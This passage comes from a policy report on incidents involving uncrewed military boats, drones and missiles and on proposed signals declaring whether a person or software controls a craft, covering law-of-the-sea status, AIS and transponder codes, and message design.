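Iran used the same justification in 2022, saying that American drones were a danger to shipping. On 30 August a Revolutionary Guard ship in the Persian Gulf began towing an American Saildrone, a small uncrewed boat that sails itself between points while people monitor it from shore. The ship released it about four hours later, after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Two days later an Iranian frigate in the Red Sea seized two more and kept them overnight. American officials said those two came back without their cameras.

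A declaration that software was steering would have made this excuse easier to use. Karlik, a US Navy officer, warned in 2019 that a government could call a rival's autonomous vessel "wayward or unresponsive" and tow it away. That government could cite a broadcast saying the craft had lost its link as evidence. The owner could reduce the danger by adding that a recovery ship is on its way. The Bowditch's crew in effect did this, but China took the glider anyway.

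In September 2026 the United States responded differently to an attempt on the same type of craft. American forces destroyed two small Iranian boats that tried to take an uncrewed Saildrone off Iran, according to Toropin (2026) in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*. Iranian state media reported an attack on two fishing boats and said several fishermen were missing, so people may have died. The two countries had been at war for more than six months, which explains the change in response better than anything about the drone.

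The week before, Iranian state television had reported the capture of an American underwater drone, a Dive-LD, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. An American spokesman said that it had malfunctioned during a survey and that it was an older model with no sensitive data. The spokesman publicly declared a fault, but did so to make the captured drone look worthless. The drone had threatened nobody, so Iran had no response to reconsider. In December The Maritime Executive's *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026) described an Iranian news agency's picture of another type of American drone lying on a beach. The hull number, 323, is visible, but it is not clear from the picture whether a person, a program or the current brought the boat ashore.

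### Aircraft over the Gulf and the Black Sea

Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. An Iranian commander also said his forces had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people on board. If so, the Iranians cared whether anyone was on board, but hardly cared whether a human or software was in control.

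President Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying it might have killed 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed drone. He also suggested that an Iranian general or somebody else had made a mistake, although Tehran had offered no such excuse and was boasting of its success. This fits Leys's argument that a government looking for a way out can use an explanation it has little reason to believe. No declaration about the drone could have removed the uncertainty here, because it was about a human chain of command.

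The collision with the American Reaper in March 2023 shows how hard it can be to establish intent even when both sides know people are in control. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said the interception was intentional but that he did not know whether the contact was. Moscow denied that its aircraft had touched the drone, and the Pentagon published video from the Reaper's camera.

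Six months earlier a Russian fighter had released a missile near a crewed British surveillance aircraft over the same sea. Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Parliament that Moscow blamed a technical malfunction and that Britain did not regard the episode as a deliberate escalation. According to leaked American documents and later press reports, however, the pilot misunderstood an instruction from the ground and fired, and the missile failed. London may have believed the Russian explanation or merely found it convenient. Either way, a claim of mechanical failure that was at best incomplete helped to close a very dangerous incident.

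### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile, which had no warhead, came down at 6:50 in the evening near the town of Mian Channu, about 125 kilometres inside the country. It damaged a wall but hurt nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day and named the Indian city of Sirsa as the launch area. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that India confirmed the launch only on 11 March. In a statement quoted by DW (2022), India blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable".

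Pakistan had therefore decided how to respond before it had any explanation. At the briefing on 10 March its military spokesman said the missile was "certainly unarmed" and attributed no intention to India, according to the Stimson Center. Frank O'Donnell, interviewed by South Asian Voices, lists what may have persuaded Pakistan's officers:

- India had launched one missile, when an attack would probably have involved several.
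- Pakistani surveillance may have shown that it carried no warhead.
- Indian forces were not making other movements, and there was no unusual radio traffic.

This is guesswork from outside, though it fits the precise launch and flight times that Pakistan published.

India could hardly have got a message to Pakistan while the missile was in the air. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the flight time from northern or central India at two to five minutes, too short for a hotline call. USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, cites reports that Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike and then held back. A call soon after the flight could have made those preparations unnecessary, but it would probably not have changed the outcome, since Pakistan held back without one.

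India had the means to make such a call. The Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, points to a 1991 agreement that requires each country to promptly report accidental violations of the other's airspace, and to a hotline between senior officers that India did not use. Kimball also mentions a 2005 agreement on advance notice of missile tests, but it covers ballistic missiles, and the BrahMos is a cruise missile that India fired by accident. Pakistan objected to the silence as much as to the missile. Its Press Information Department published a list of questions, including why India had said nothing until Pakistan announced the incident and whether "rogue elements" had handled the weapon.

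Indian officials may have delayed because they did not know what had happened. A government can usually establish within minutes that no leader ordered a launch, but finding out what failed takes longer. A useful first message would therefore say only that nobody ordered the launch and that the government is investigating. India instead denied intent and gave a cause in the same statement, and that cause was wrong or at least incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* cites Indian defence sources who said that a launch required someone to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes. In August an Indian inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*.

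Pakistan, which had called the original explanation "simplistic", also rejected the result of the inquiry and repeated its demand for a joint investigation (Asia News Network, *Pakistan rejects India’s ‘purported closure’ of inquiry into missile accidentally fired*, 2022). India never agreed to one. Its lawyer later told a court that the launch could have led to war (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*).

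The two clearest messages blaming a machine, Russia's about the missile near the British aircraft and India's about the BrahMos, left out what people had done. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that officials offer a mechanical explanation first. If a state reports a "technical malfunction" on the first day, a rival should probably take it as a claim that the launch was unintended, and wait for evidence about the cause.

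Pakistan would find a repeat of the 2022 accident harder to judge. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and India used the BrahMos against Pakistan deliberately for the first time, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*. Suppose the evidence of 2022, a lone unarmed missile and quiet forces, is ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack. An officer who initially sees a 20% chance of an attack would lower that to about 2%. One who starts at 90%, as might be reasonable in a crisis, would lower it only to 47%. A prompt and credible message would help the second officer far more, but that officer would also have more reason to suspect a trick.

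### Drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Belarus, Russia's ally, warned Poland that drones were heading its way. The Belarusian chief of staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said afterwards that jamming had sent them off course. His Polish counterpart, Wiesław Kukuła, acknowledged the warning. Polish and Dutch fighters shot several drones down, and NATO soon strengthened its air defences in the east. Russia said that it had not planned to hit targets in Poland.

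Poland could use the warning at once because it specified where to look, and radar soon confirmed it. But Poland rejected the explanation. When Trump said that the incursion could have been a mistake, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not.

The number of drones made the excuse less plausible, whereas India's had been more plausible in 2022 because only one missile was involved. Russia launched over 400 drones that night. If each had an independent 1% chance of straying into Poland, about four would be expected to do so, and 20 would be almost impossible. But jamming can push many drones off course together, so the number alone does not prove intent. The location of the jamming and the routes Russia had programmed would be much better evidence, but Russia did not publish its routes.

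Incursions of this kind have continued. In October 2026, Romanian F-16s shot down two attack drones over Romania's territorial sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *Romania Shoots Down Two Suspected Russian Drones in NATO Airspace* (2026). Like the destroyer's captain, the pilots had reason to fire whether the drones had strayed or were flying their intended course.

### Does losing a machine calm a confrontation?

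The United States did not respond with bombing in the glider, Global Hawk or Reaper incidents. Many analysts conclude that uncrewed craft make confrontations safer, because a government that has lost only a machine faces less pressure at home to retaliate. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review says that destroying them has far less political weight than attacking a crewed ship. War on the Rocks compares such losses to a pressure-release valve that could let states push each other hard in a crisis and still step back. Some wargames support this view.

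Panter, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, disputes this on several grounds in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, written soon after the Reaper was lost.

Navies will usually operate uncrewed ships in networks with crewed ones, so a rival that disables or hacks one uncrewed ship may damage a whole fleet's ability to see or communicate. Small scouting boats would also be natural first targets for a navy that wanted to blind its enemy before an attack. The owner of a lost scout might then ask whether a war had begun, and the absence of casualties would do little to reassure it.

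Uncrewed craft may also create moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they expect to suffer less from them. A navy that thinks its uncrewed boats are harmless may send them closer to a rival's coast or nuclear submarines, and the rival may take this for preparation for an attack. Whether the total risk rises depends on how much behaviour changes. Suppose a navy makes ten risky approaches a year with crewed aircraft, the rival brings one down in 1% of them, and half of these losses lead to fighting. The expected number of fights is 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year. With drones, the rival is less inhibited and brings one down in 10% of approaches, but only 2% of losses lead to fighting, so the expected number is 10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02. Switching to drones would therefore raise the risk only if the navy then made more than 25 approaches a year.

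Panter also doubts that experience with aircraft carries over to ships. After an attempted hack, an aerial drone is home within hours and engineers can examine it. A boat may stay at sea for weeks, so its owner will find it harder to tell a routine fault from sabotage. The Dive-LD illustrates this, since the United States said its drone had malfunctioned but Iran had the drone. During the decades-long move to uncrewed fleets, some boats that look empty may have a few people on board, so a rival could kill sailors while believing it was destroying a machine.

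In the recorded cases, governments reacted mildly after losing a machine, as the optimists say, but a mild reaction can also encourage the attacker. Panter thinks the Russians probably understood that wrecking a drone would not bring retaliation, and China and Iran may have made the same calculation about gliders and sail drones. Karlik feared in 2019 that Beijing would read the mild American response to the glider's seizure as permission. The September 2026 shooting also shows that an owner may use lethal force to keep a machine.

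Studies have not settled whether uncrewed systems make escalation more likely. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, by the American naval research centre CNA, examined the systems that navies expected to field between 2017 and 2025. The Forge, an Australian defence website, says that CNA judged automated systems likely to be escalatory, but objects that the analysis was largely conceptual and lacked real cases. *Caught in the Undertow* (Baker 2025), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, covers hostile uses of uncrewed craft that stop short of war. It draws on dozens of books, papers and press reports, and concludes that the overall effect of such uses on escalation is unclear. It also warns that small incidents can accumulate until one of them triggers escalation, and that the government responsible cannot know in advance which one it will be.

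Baker, like Leys, warns of false claims of malfunction. Panter adds that as a vessel acts more autonomously, its conduct becomes easier to trace to its programming, but it becomes harder to tell whether anyone intended a particular action.

The mild responses to lost machines suggest that declaring "nobody is on board" may be more valuable than declaring "software is in control". The first claim would also be easier to check, at least after a boarding. But it might mark the craft as safe to attack, and an owner who suspected this would leave the marking off.

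### Ship, warship or device

The United States called its glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that it belonged to the state and no other state could seize it. China called it "unidentified equipment", which avoided acknowledging that status. Whether a state may seize an uncrewed craft therefore depends largely on the craft's legal status, on which lawyers have not agreed. Baker, who is not a lawyer, surveys their arguments.

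| Status | What it gives the owner | Difficulty for an uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | A right of innocent passage through other states' territorial seas | A ship should be "in the charge of a master" |
| Warship | Other states may not board it or use force to enforce their laws on it | The law of the sea requires a crew under military discipline |
| Device or weapon | Possibly immunity as state property | Probably no right of innocent passage |

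Most writers Baker cites accept that at least some uncrewed craft can be ships. They would judge a craft by what it can do, and a master ashore may be enough if the craft sails safely. Global ECCO raises practical objections, such as how a craft with nobody on board could keep a lookout or help people in distress.

Warship status is more contested, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires warships to have a crew. Some read this strictly and say an uncrewed boat cannot qualify. Others argue that the drafters wanted to distinguish state warships from privateers and had no reason to consider uncrewed boats, so sailors who control a boat from ashore under military discipline serve the same purpose. Lawyers made similar adjustments for submarines. Many uncrewed navy boats may not need warship status, since government ships on non-commercial service have immunity anyway. But the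 convention does not expressly extend immunity to craft that are not ships, and a small glider may not count as a ship.

Declaring that no person is controlling an uncrewed boat could weaken its owner's legal position. The argument for treating the boat as a warship relies on it having a crew somewhere else, and the declaration gives a rival a reason to say that there is no crew at all. Declaring human control strengthens the owner's claim, so navies have a motive to do it too often. Baker adds that the degree of human control also affects who is liable after an accident. Two governments could remove part of this motive by agreeing that a craft's control mode does not affect its immunity.

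The International Maritime Organization is drafting a code for autonomous ships, but Baker cites an expectation that it will not take effect until 2032. The code mainly covers safety and liability, with little on military confrontation. Until it takes effect, a captain who meets an unfamiliar boat may not know which rules protect it. Baker expects uncrewed craft to receive less deference than crewed ships and warns that a state could use them as bait to provoke a seizure or an attack.

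### What the record leaves out

The most systematic count comes from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025) uses public information from 2019 to 2024 and lists 60 military development programmes in 17 countries and 43 verified attacks by uncrewed ships and submarines. It recorded one attack in 2019, none in 2020 and at least 22 in 2024. Almost half of the craft carry weapons or could, 7% cannot, and the researchers could not tell for the rest.

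The counts leave out incidents that could not be verified, so the true number of attacks is probably higher. Better reporting may also explain some of the rise, although the fighting in the Black Sea and the Red Sea, where all but two of the attacks took place, is enough to explain most of it. The counts sort attacks by type of craft and by whether a state or another group was responsible, but not by control mode. They also exclude encounters without an attack, such as a rival's boat passing a destroyer at 300 metres.

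The public record of incidents is biased against declarations of human or autonomous control. If two navies privately exchanged messages about control in 100 encounters and 99 passed quietly, the public would probably hear only about the other one. Reported cases also come disproportionately from wars or from rivals who wanted a confrontation, where a declaration can help least. Nobody can measure this bias without a count of uneventful encounters.

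States could improve the record slightly through their annual reports of arms transfers to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The register's warship category mostly covers vessels of 500 tonnes or more, and García García and colleagues found no uncrewed craft that heavy among those whose weight they could find. They suggest several remedies, including a lower threshold and a note on whether a reported vessel is uncrewed. Such a note would be a very limited declaration, since it would reach rivals long before any encounter and would leave out control modes.

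None of the eight recorded incidents depended on software choosing how to act towards a rival's forces, which is the problem the proposals of 2021 and 2023 addressed. People flew the Reaper, and operators steered most of the explosive boats in the Black Sea by video link. Gliders and sail drones follow routes that people set and can change. Even the drones over Poland had probably either followed programmed routes or strayed from them.

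Underwater craft come closest to that kind of autonomy, because radio barely reaches them and so designers have to give them more independence. UNIDIR found more development programmes for underwater craft than for surface craft, yet surface craft carried out nearly all the attacks. It also found reports of unidentified craft washing ashore in Indonesia, Romania, Turkey and Britain. In those cases, outsiders did not know who owned the craft or whether anyone had been in control.

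## Signals that already show who controls a craft

Merchant ships and airliners also meet craft with nobody on board, so civil regulators have had to decide what everyone nearby needs to know about them. Civil shipping and aviation have several signals that indicate something about how a craft is controlled. Nobody designed these signals for use between rivals, and most people who send them have little reason to lie, but unlike military declarations, they have a record of use.

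### At sea

The oldest of these signals warns other ships to keep clear. Under the international collision regulations, a vessel "not under command" shows two red lights, one above the other, or two balls by day. If it is moving through the water, it must also show its sidelights and sternlight, according to the rule quoted in Starpath's *Vessel not under command, not making way*.

Under the regulations, a ship is "not under command" when something exceptional, such as a jammed rudder, leaves it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require, even with a full crew on the bridge. An uncrewed boat that has lost its radio link but still avoids traffic under its own software does not fit this definition. If it showed the two red lights that signal this status, it would mislead other ships and gain a priority it should not have, since most vessels must keep out of the way of a ship showing them. Some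 crews already misuse the lights by showing them while they drift with working engines, waiting for orders.

A crew can also be mistaken about how its own ship is being controlled. In August 2017 sailors on the American destroyer John S. McCain, near Singapore, believed that their steering had failed, when they had passed it to another console on the same bridge. The destroyer turned across the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision. American accident investigators found that the crew had not told nearby ships about the apparent failure, although the emergency procedure required it. The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) lists "control confusion" among the risks of uncrewed craft, so a navy might well misreport a boat's control mode by mistake.

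Ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over VHF radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026) has large ships report every ten seconds at low speed and every two seconds above 23 knots. Each report includes a status, such as "at anchor", "aground" or "not under command". A separate message gives the type of ship, where 35 means a warship or naval auxiliary. Neither the status codes nor the ship-type codes include an entry for a vessel with nobody on board or one that software is steering, though both have unused numbers that ITU could assign.

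The standard uses the word "autonomous" for a transmitter that sets its own reporting schedule, so an officer who read that a station was in autonomous mode would learn nothing about who was steering.

AIS can detect a garbled message but not a false one. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. Ships can also switch AIS to a silent mode, and warships often do.

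CHIRP, a British scheme that collects confidential reports of near misses, describes in *Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels* a case where officers had AIS and radar but could not predict what an uncrewed vessel would do. A large ship in the North Atlantic met two small uncrewed vessels about 45 minutes apart. It detected both at seven nautical miles, although they were hard to see even in a mild sea. The officers judged that the second was drifting and would pass 0.2 nautical miles to starboard, so they turned to port to widen the gap to 0.4 or 0.5. As the ship came closer, the small vessel sped up to about five knots and began to cross the ship's bow, forcing the ship to turn at once.

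A declaration that the vessel was being steered, whether by software or by a remote operator, might have made the officers less sure that it would stay put. They needed to know whether it was about to move, and in which direction. An AIS status of "under way" would not have helped, because a drifting ship also counts as under way. This is one side's account, and the vessel's operators might tell it differently. CHIRP advises seafarers to treat uncrewed vessels like any others and to call them by radio when in doubt, since a human master is responsible for each one and somebody should answer.

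### In the air and on the road

Aviation has the signal that comes closest to what advocates of declarations have in mind. An aircraft's transponder answers radar with a four-digit code, and 7400 means that an uncrewed aircraft has lost the link to its pilot. The United States has used this code since 10 November 2016, according to *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), in which CANSO, the air traffic industry's association, urged worldwide adoption. Britain followed on 7 May 2026. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* notes that the UN's aviation body has not yet recognised the code. It also explains that the older codes were unsuitable because 7600, for radio failure, implies that a pilot still controls the aircraft, and 7700 implies an emergency that may threaten lives.

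Some aircraft switch automatically to transponder code 7400 when the control link fails. Others were still sending 7600 when the United States introduced 7400, so the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) told controllers to keep treating those cases as lost links too.

The transponder code 7400 shows only that an uncrewed aircraft has lost its control link, and it is useful mainly because the controller already knows what should happen next. In Britain, anyone flying an uncrewed aircraft out of sight in controlled airspace must brief controllers beforehand on the route it will take if its link fails. When 7400 appears, controllers expect the aircraft to follow that route, and the pilot contacts them with updates. UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026) tells controllers to regard the code as unverified. If the aircraft leaves the briefed route,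 or if they have no details of the flight, they must treat it as an unknown aircraft whatever its code. American controllers likewise look up the programmed procedure and follow their emergency rules if the aircraft departs from it, according to FAA's *Beacon/ADS-B Systems*.

A rival's fighter pilot, who has had no briefing, would learn from code 7400 that a link had failed but not where the aircraft would go, and under the British rule the aircraft would still be unknown. Two air forces that wanted to use the code would first have to tell each other how their aircraft behave after losing a link, though they would not need to disclose any mission. It might be enough to promise that every aircraft of a given type will climb, turn away from the border and fly home.

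Drones and cars have newer signals. American rules require most registered drones to broadcast an identity, their position and speed, and the position of the control station or take-off point, usually over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. This remote identification helps the police find the operator, but it does not show whether the operator is steering at that moment. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz got permission in California and Nevada to fit turquoise lamps that light up when a car is driving itself, partly so that the police can see why the driver is not watching the road. Researchers have studied how people react to marked cars, but too few are on the road for accident figures to be informative.

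| Signal | Message | Carrier | Authentication | Record in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not under command" | I cannot manoeuvre to avoid you | Two red lights or two balls | None | Decades of use, some of it for convenience |
| AIS | My identity, position and status | VHF data broadcast | None | Near-universal on large merchant ships, with false tracks of warships |
| Code 7400 | My control link has failed | Radar transponder | A prior briefing and the pilot's call | United States since 2016, Britain since May 2026 |
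| Drone remote identification | Where the drone and its operator are | Bluetooth or Wi-Fi | Registration, but the usual broadcast has no signature | Compulsory for most American drones since 2023 |
| Turquoise car lamps | The car is driving itself | Lamps | A regulator approves the car | Very few cars |

### The code for autonomous ships

The fullest civil description of control modes is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code that governments could apply from 1 July 2026. Baker's date of 2032 for such a code matches the plan for a compulsory version. IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other navigation aids, gives the planned date as 1 January 2032 in *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024). IALA also expected IMO to adopt the voluntary code in the first half of 2025.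 IMO adopted it a year late, so the 2032 date may slip as well. The code covers cargo ships and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service.

It defines a ship's mode of operation function by function. For each mode, the owner should set out which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether a person or software performs them, who supervises, and whether those involved are on board or ashore. The ship's certificate comes with a form that lists these details for each phase of a voyage. The invented boat's changes of steering mode over one night would fit the form quite well, although the form has no line for weapons. In every mode, one human master is responsible for the ship at any given time and should have the means to intervene.

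The ship should also keep logs for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct its operations, including decisions made by software. The flag state and accident investigators can ask for these logs, but a foreign navy cannot. Logs of this kind might still serve as proof in a military scheme.

The code does not require a ship to show its mode to other ships, which receive only the signals that the ordinary collision rules demand. A ship that can no longer operate within its approved limits should enter a fallback state, a safe condition that its designers have set in advance, and notify its own crew and remote operators. Displays on board and in the control centre should show which of them has control. Remote operators should be able to talk to outsiders through the ship's radio.

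The omission probably follows from one of the code's stated aims, that all ships should be able to coexist safely whether software or a remote operator is in control. If an autonomous ship obeys the same rules as its neighbours, an officer on a passing tanker doesn't need to know which of the two is controlling it. This is a good argument against declarations for ordinary traffic, but a weaker one for the destroyer's captain, who wants to know why the boat is approaching.

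In some settings, civil authorities want to know who controls a craft. Margat and Stadermann, in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*, note that IMO's review found that the collision rules needed amending for the most autonomous ships, including the parts on lights, shapes and sound signals. IALA's *Provision of VTS to Autonomous and Conventional Ships*, a draft guideline for the shore stations that advise ships in busy waters, includes "real time awareness of entity in command" under digital communication. The US Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) suggests that operators of uncrewed craft be ready to give its local officers a contact point, their control modes and their procedures for lost communications. It says the officers should then announce the operation to mariners by radio. The guidance is not binding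 and exempts public vessels, including those of foreign governments.

### What a military message would contain

Two navies would first need terms that mean the same to both, and civil bodies have not settled on any. IMO's earlier scheme had four degrees of autonomy for whole ships. The US Coast Guard names four modes, from manual operation to "human-out-of-the-loop", and the European Defence Agency has five methods of control: operated, directed, delegated, monitored and autonomous. A boat that steers itself while a person watches is "human-on-the-loop" in the American list, presumably "monitored" in the European one, and could be either of the top two degrees in the old IMO scheme. Crossley (2026), writing for a ship insurer in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, reports that forms asking for a vessel's "degree of autonomy" have confused the owners of conventional ships, even though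 they had time to ask their insurer what the question meant.

It would be safer for the message to report facts, such as whether anyone can change the boat's course now. The version below covers identity, control mode by function, link status, time and a contact point, with two additions, one for swarms and one for orders given hours earlier. The sizes are in bits and mostly follow those AIS uses for similar data.

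| Field | Possible contents | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The craft's AIS number, already part of every AIS message | 0 extra |
| Steering | Remotely operated, supervised, autonomous, not stated | 2 |
| Weapons | None, locked, remotely operated, supervised, autonomous, not stated | 3 |
| Link | Working, weak, lost, not stated | 2 |
| Behaviour without a link | Stop, return to base, circle, finish the task, other | 3 |
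| Time of this message | Day, hour and minute | 16 |
| Last time a person could change its orders | Day, hour and minute | 16 |
| Craft per supervisor | Up to 255 | 8 |
| Contact point | AIS number of a ship or shore station that will answer | 30 |

The declaration totals 80 bits, or 10 bytes. AIS lets a ship broadcast data of its own design after a two-byte label, and the shortest such message holds 12 bytes including the label, so the declaration fits exactly without any change to the standard. The simplest AIS sets, which many small craft carry, may not send messages of this type, so a navy would have to fit those craft with a better set.

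Suppose the twelve-metre boat lost its link at 02:10 and broadcasts this message at 02:16. The destroyer's captain learns that software is steering, that the weapon is locked, that the boat is heading for its base, and which ship to call. The captain can check the boat's heading on radar. If its base lies to the north but it keeps heading south, the captain should treat it as unknown, as a British controller does with an aircraft off its briefed route.

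To stop an impostor, the owner could add a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A common kind takes 64 bytes. The label brings the total to 66, and the longest message a ship may normally send holds 68. The declaration and its signature would take up four of AIS's time slots, and a ship may use 20 a minute for messages of this kind, so the boat could repeat the pair every 12 seconds. The signature would have to cover the boat's position, or someone could record the message and replay it from another place. The navies would have to exchange public keys in advance. A valid signature would prove who sent the declaration, but the declaration could still be false.

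A marking on the hull is legally easier to introduce but can convey much less. The collision regulations, reproduced in Knowledge of Sea's *Rule of the Road (COLREG)*, let governments prescribe additional signal lights for ships of war. The American version, in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), adds that, as far as possible, such lights must not be mistakable for existing ones. A turquoise light might fail that test, because on a dark night it could look like the green light on a ship's starboard side, and another captain would misjudge which way the boat was heading. A government that does not regard its uncrewed boats as warships would also need another legal basis for the light.

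### Five minutes at sea, 72 seconds in the air

Two ships heading straight toward each other at 30 knots each cover the five nautical miles between them in five minutes. Two aircraft closing at 1,000 knots cover 20 nautical miles in 72 seconds. A declaration has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it.

If a ship's crew needs a minute each to identify an approaching boat, decide what to do, and warn it or prepare to fire, two minutes remain to receive a declaration and perhaps ask a question. If an aircrew needs 50 seconds for the same steps, it has 22 seconds left, barely enough for one radio call and a prompt answer. These allowances are guesses, but even if the crews worked faster, they would not have time for a telephone call between headquarters. The 27-minute delay on the line over Syria was more than five times as long as the ships have.

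The ranges and delivery times below are rough, and they assume a small boat with a low antenna.

| Channel | Speed | Range | Jamming | Faking | Loss of stealth | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Immediate once in sight | About 2 nautical miles | Radio jamming has no effect | Easy | High at night | Ships, but late |
| Voice radio | 20 to 60 seconds per exchange | 10 to 20 nautical miles between ships | Easy | Easy | Only while someone is speaking | Ships, and aircraft barely |
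| Data broadcast or transponder | 2 to 12 seconds | As for voice, and much farther between aircraft | Easy | Easy without a signature | High, since it repeats | Ships and aircraft |
| Advance notice | Hours or days | Unlimited | Difficult | Difficult | Reveals area and dates | Both, if it arrives before they meet |
| Call between commands | Minutes to an hour | Unlimited | Difficult | Difficult | None at the scene | Neither, but useful afterwards |

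The choice of field within a broadcast matters as much as the choice of channel, because it affects how soon other ships receive the control mode. AIS sends a ship's type only every six minutes, unless someone changes or requests it. If ITU used one of the spare ship types to mean "autonomous", a destroyer that first picked up an autonomous boat at five miles could meet it before the label arrived. A control mode sent in the status field of the position report would arrive within seconds.

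Lamps come into view too late for most decisions. The regulations require an all-round light on a boat of that size to be visible at two nautical miles, which gives two minutes at a closing speed of 60 knots and seven seconds at 1,000. Software also has difficulty reading lights at night. Margat and Stadermann explain that a ship's cameras may mistake one lamp for several when the ship pitches and rolls, and that a camera needs some time to recognise the rhythm of a flashing light. They suggest checking what the cameras see against AIS or charts. A lamp may therefore be least useful when the other craft is also uncrewed. It is still worth having as a backup because it works when the radio is jammed.

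Voice on an open VHF channel lets every ship nearby hear both the question and the answer, an advantage the faster channels lack. IALA notes that shore stations and ships have relied on this to follow what is happening around them, and two navies might value having witnesses. Traffic services are now moving to digital messages, and other crews would miss a message sent only to one ship.

An advance notice cannot state what a boat is doing at a given minute, but it can explain what the short signals will mean. A navy might announce that for ten days its uncrewed boats will patrol a certain area, keep a mile from other ships, and return to base at no more than ten knots after losing a link. The 1972 agreement set a notice period of three to five days for hazardous activities.

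At sea, the best combination is probably an advance notice, the short data broadcast within a few miles of a rival's ships, and a named station that answers the radio. In the air, there is time only for a transponder code and an advance notice that explains it. Calls between commands come after the encounter.

### Announcing a loss of control

The most useful single declaration would be that nobody can currently recall a craft, and why. If the link has failed but the software still steers and avoids traffic, other ships can expect the craft to follow its programmed plan. If the craft cannot steer, other ships should keep clear. Two red lights already signal that a craft cannot steer, but a lost link with working steering needs its own signal at sea, equivalent to aviation's code 7400. A captain who confused the two might wait for a boat to turn when it can't.

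The craft has to send this signal itself because its operators have lost contact with it. Its designers must decide how long a silence counts as lost contact. If the boat waits 30 seconds, it covers a quarter of a nautical mile at 30 knots before it warns anyone. If it waits two seconds, every brief fade will set off an alarm, and captains will learn to ignore it. Underwater gliders are out of contact for hours by design, so their signal would have to mean that they had missed an expected report.

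A state might withhold the signal because it would show a jammer that the jamming had worked and reveal how often the links fail. The signal would also encourage a rival to take the craft, as China and Iran have done with American ones on the pretext of safety.

Invented figures show how the threat of capture could decide whether an owner sends a signal. Suppose the owner loses 10 if its boat is destroyed and 20 if a rival captures it, because of the equipment inside. If the boat drifts near a rival's ship without a signal, there is a 20% chance that the ship destroys it and a 5% chance that the rival captures it, for an expected loss of 2 + 1 = 3. With a signal, the ship's crew is less afraid of the boat and more tempted to take it, so the chances become 5% and 20%. The expected loss rises to 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, and the owner does better not to signal. If a recovery ship on its way halves the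 chance of capture to 10%, the loss with a signal falls to 2.5 and the owner should send it. This assumes that the recovery ship deters the rival, which the Bowditch did not. The figures also leave out the harm of a wider clash, and preventing one is the main reason for having the signal.

Once a navy has made the signal automatic, a boat that heads straight for a rival's destroyer without reporting a lost link will look as if somebody sent it deliberately. A government that wants to keep its rivals uncertain would refuse such a system. Others may prefer it to a signal that an official must approve, because a rival can more easily believe an automatic report of an embarrassing failure.

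The owner of an uncrewed boat would have more reason to send a lost-link signal if it brought some benefit. The 1989 agreement already requires a side that learns it is causing harmful interference to stop. Two navies could treat the signal as notice of such interference, so that any ship jamming nearby would have to switch off its jammer while the owner tried to regain control.

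## Crisis exercises and experiments on disclosure

There is no public record of two navies exchanging a lost-link signal or any other declaration of control mode, so researchers have to study how people react in invented crises. In a tabletop exercise or wargame, officers and officials receive a scenario and decide what their side would do. If the organisers give different groups different versions of the scenario, they can compare the decisions. Economists and psychologists use simpler situations and more people, and some have studied what happens when people are told that they are dealing with a machine.

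### Rules for uncrewed craft in a crisis of 2030

The exercise closest to this subject took place in Washington in 2023, shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous craft within two years. CNAS ran it with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, to test proposals that Shugart published in March 2024. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, led the exercise.

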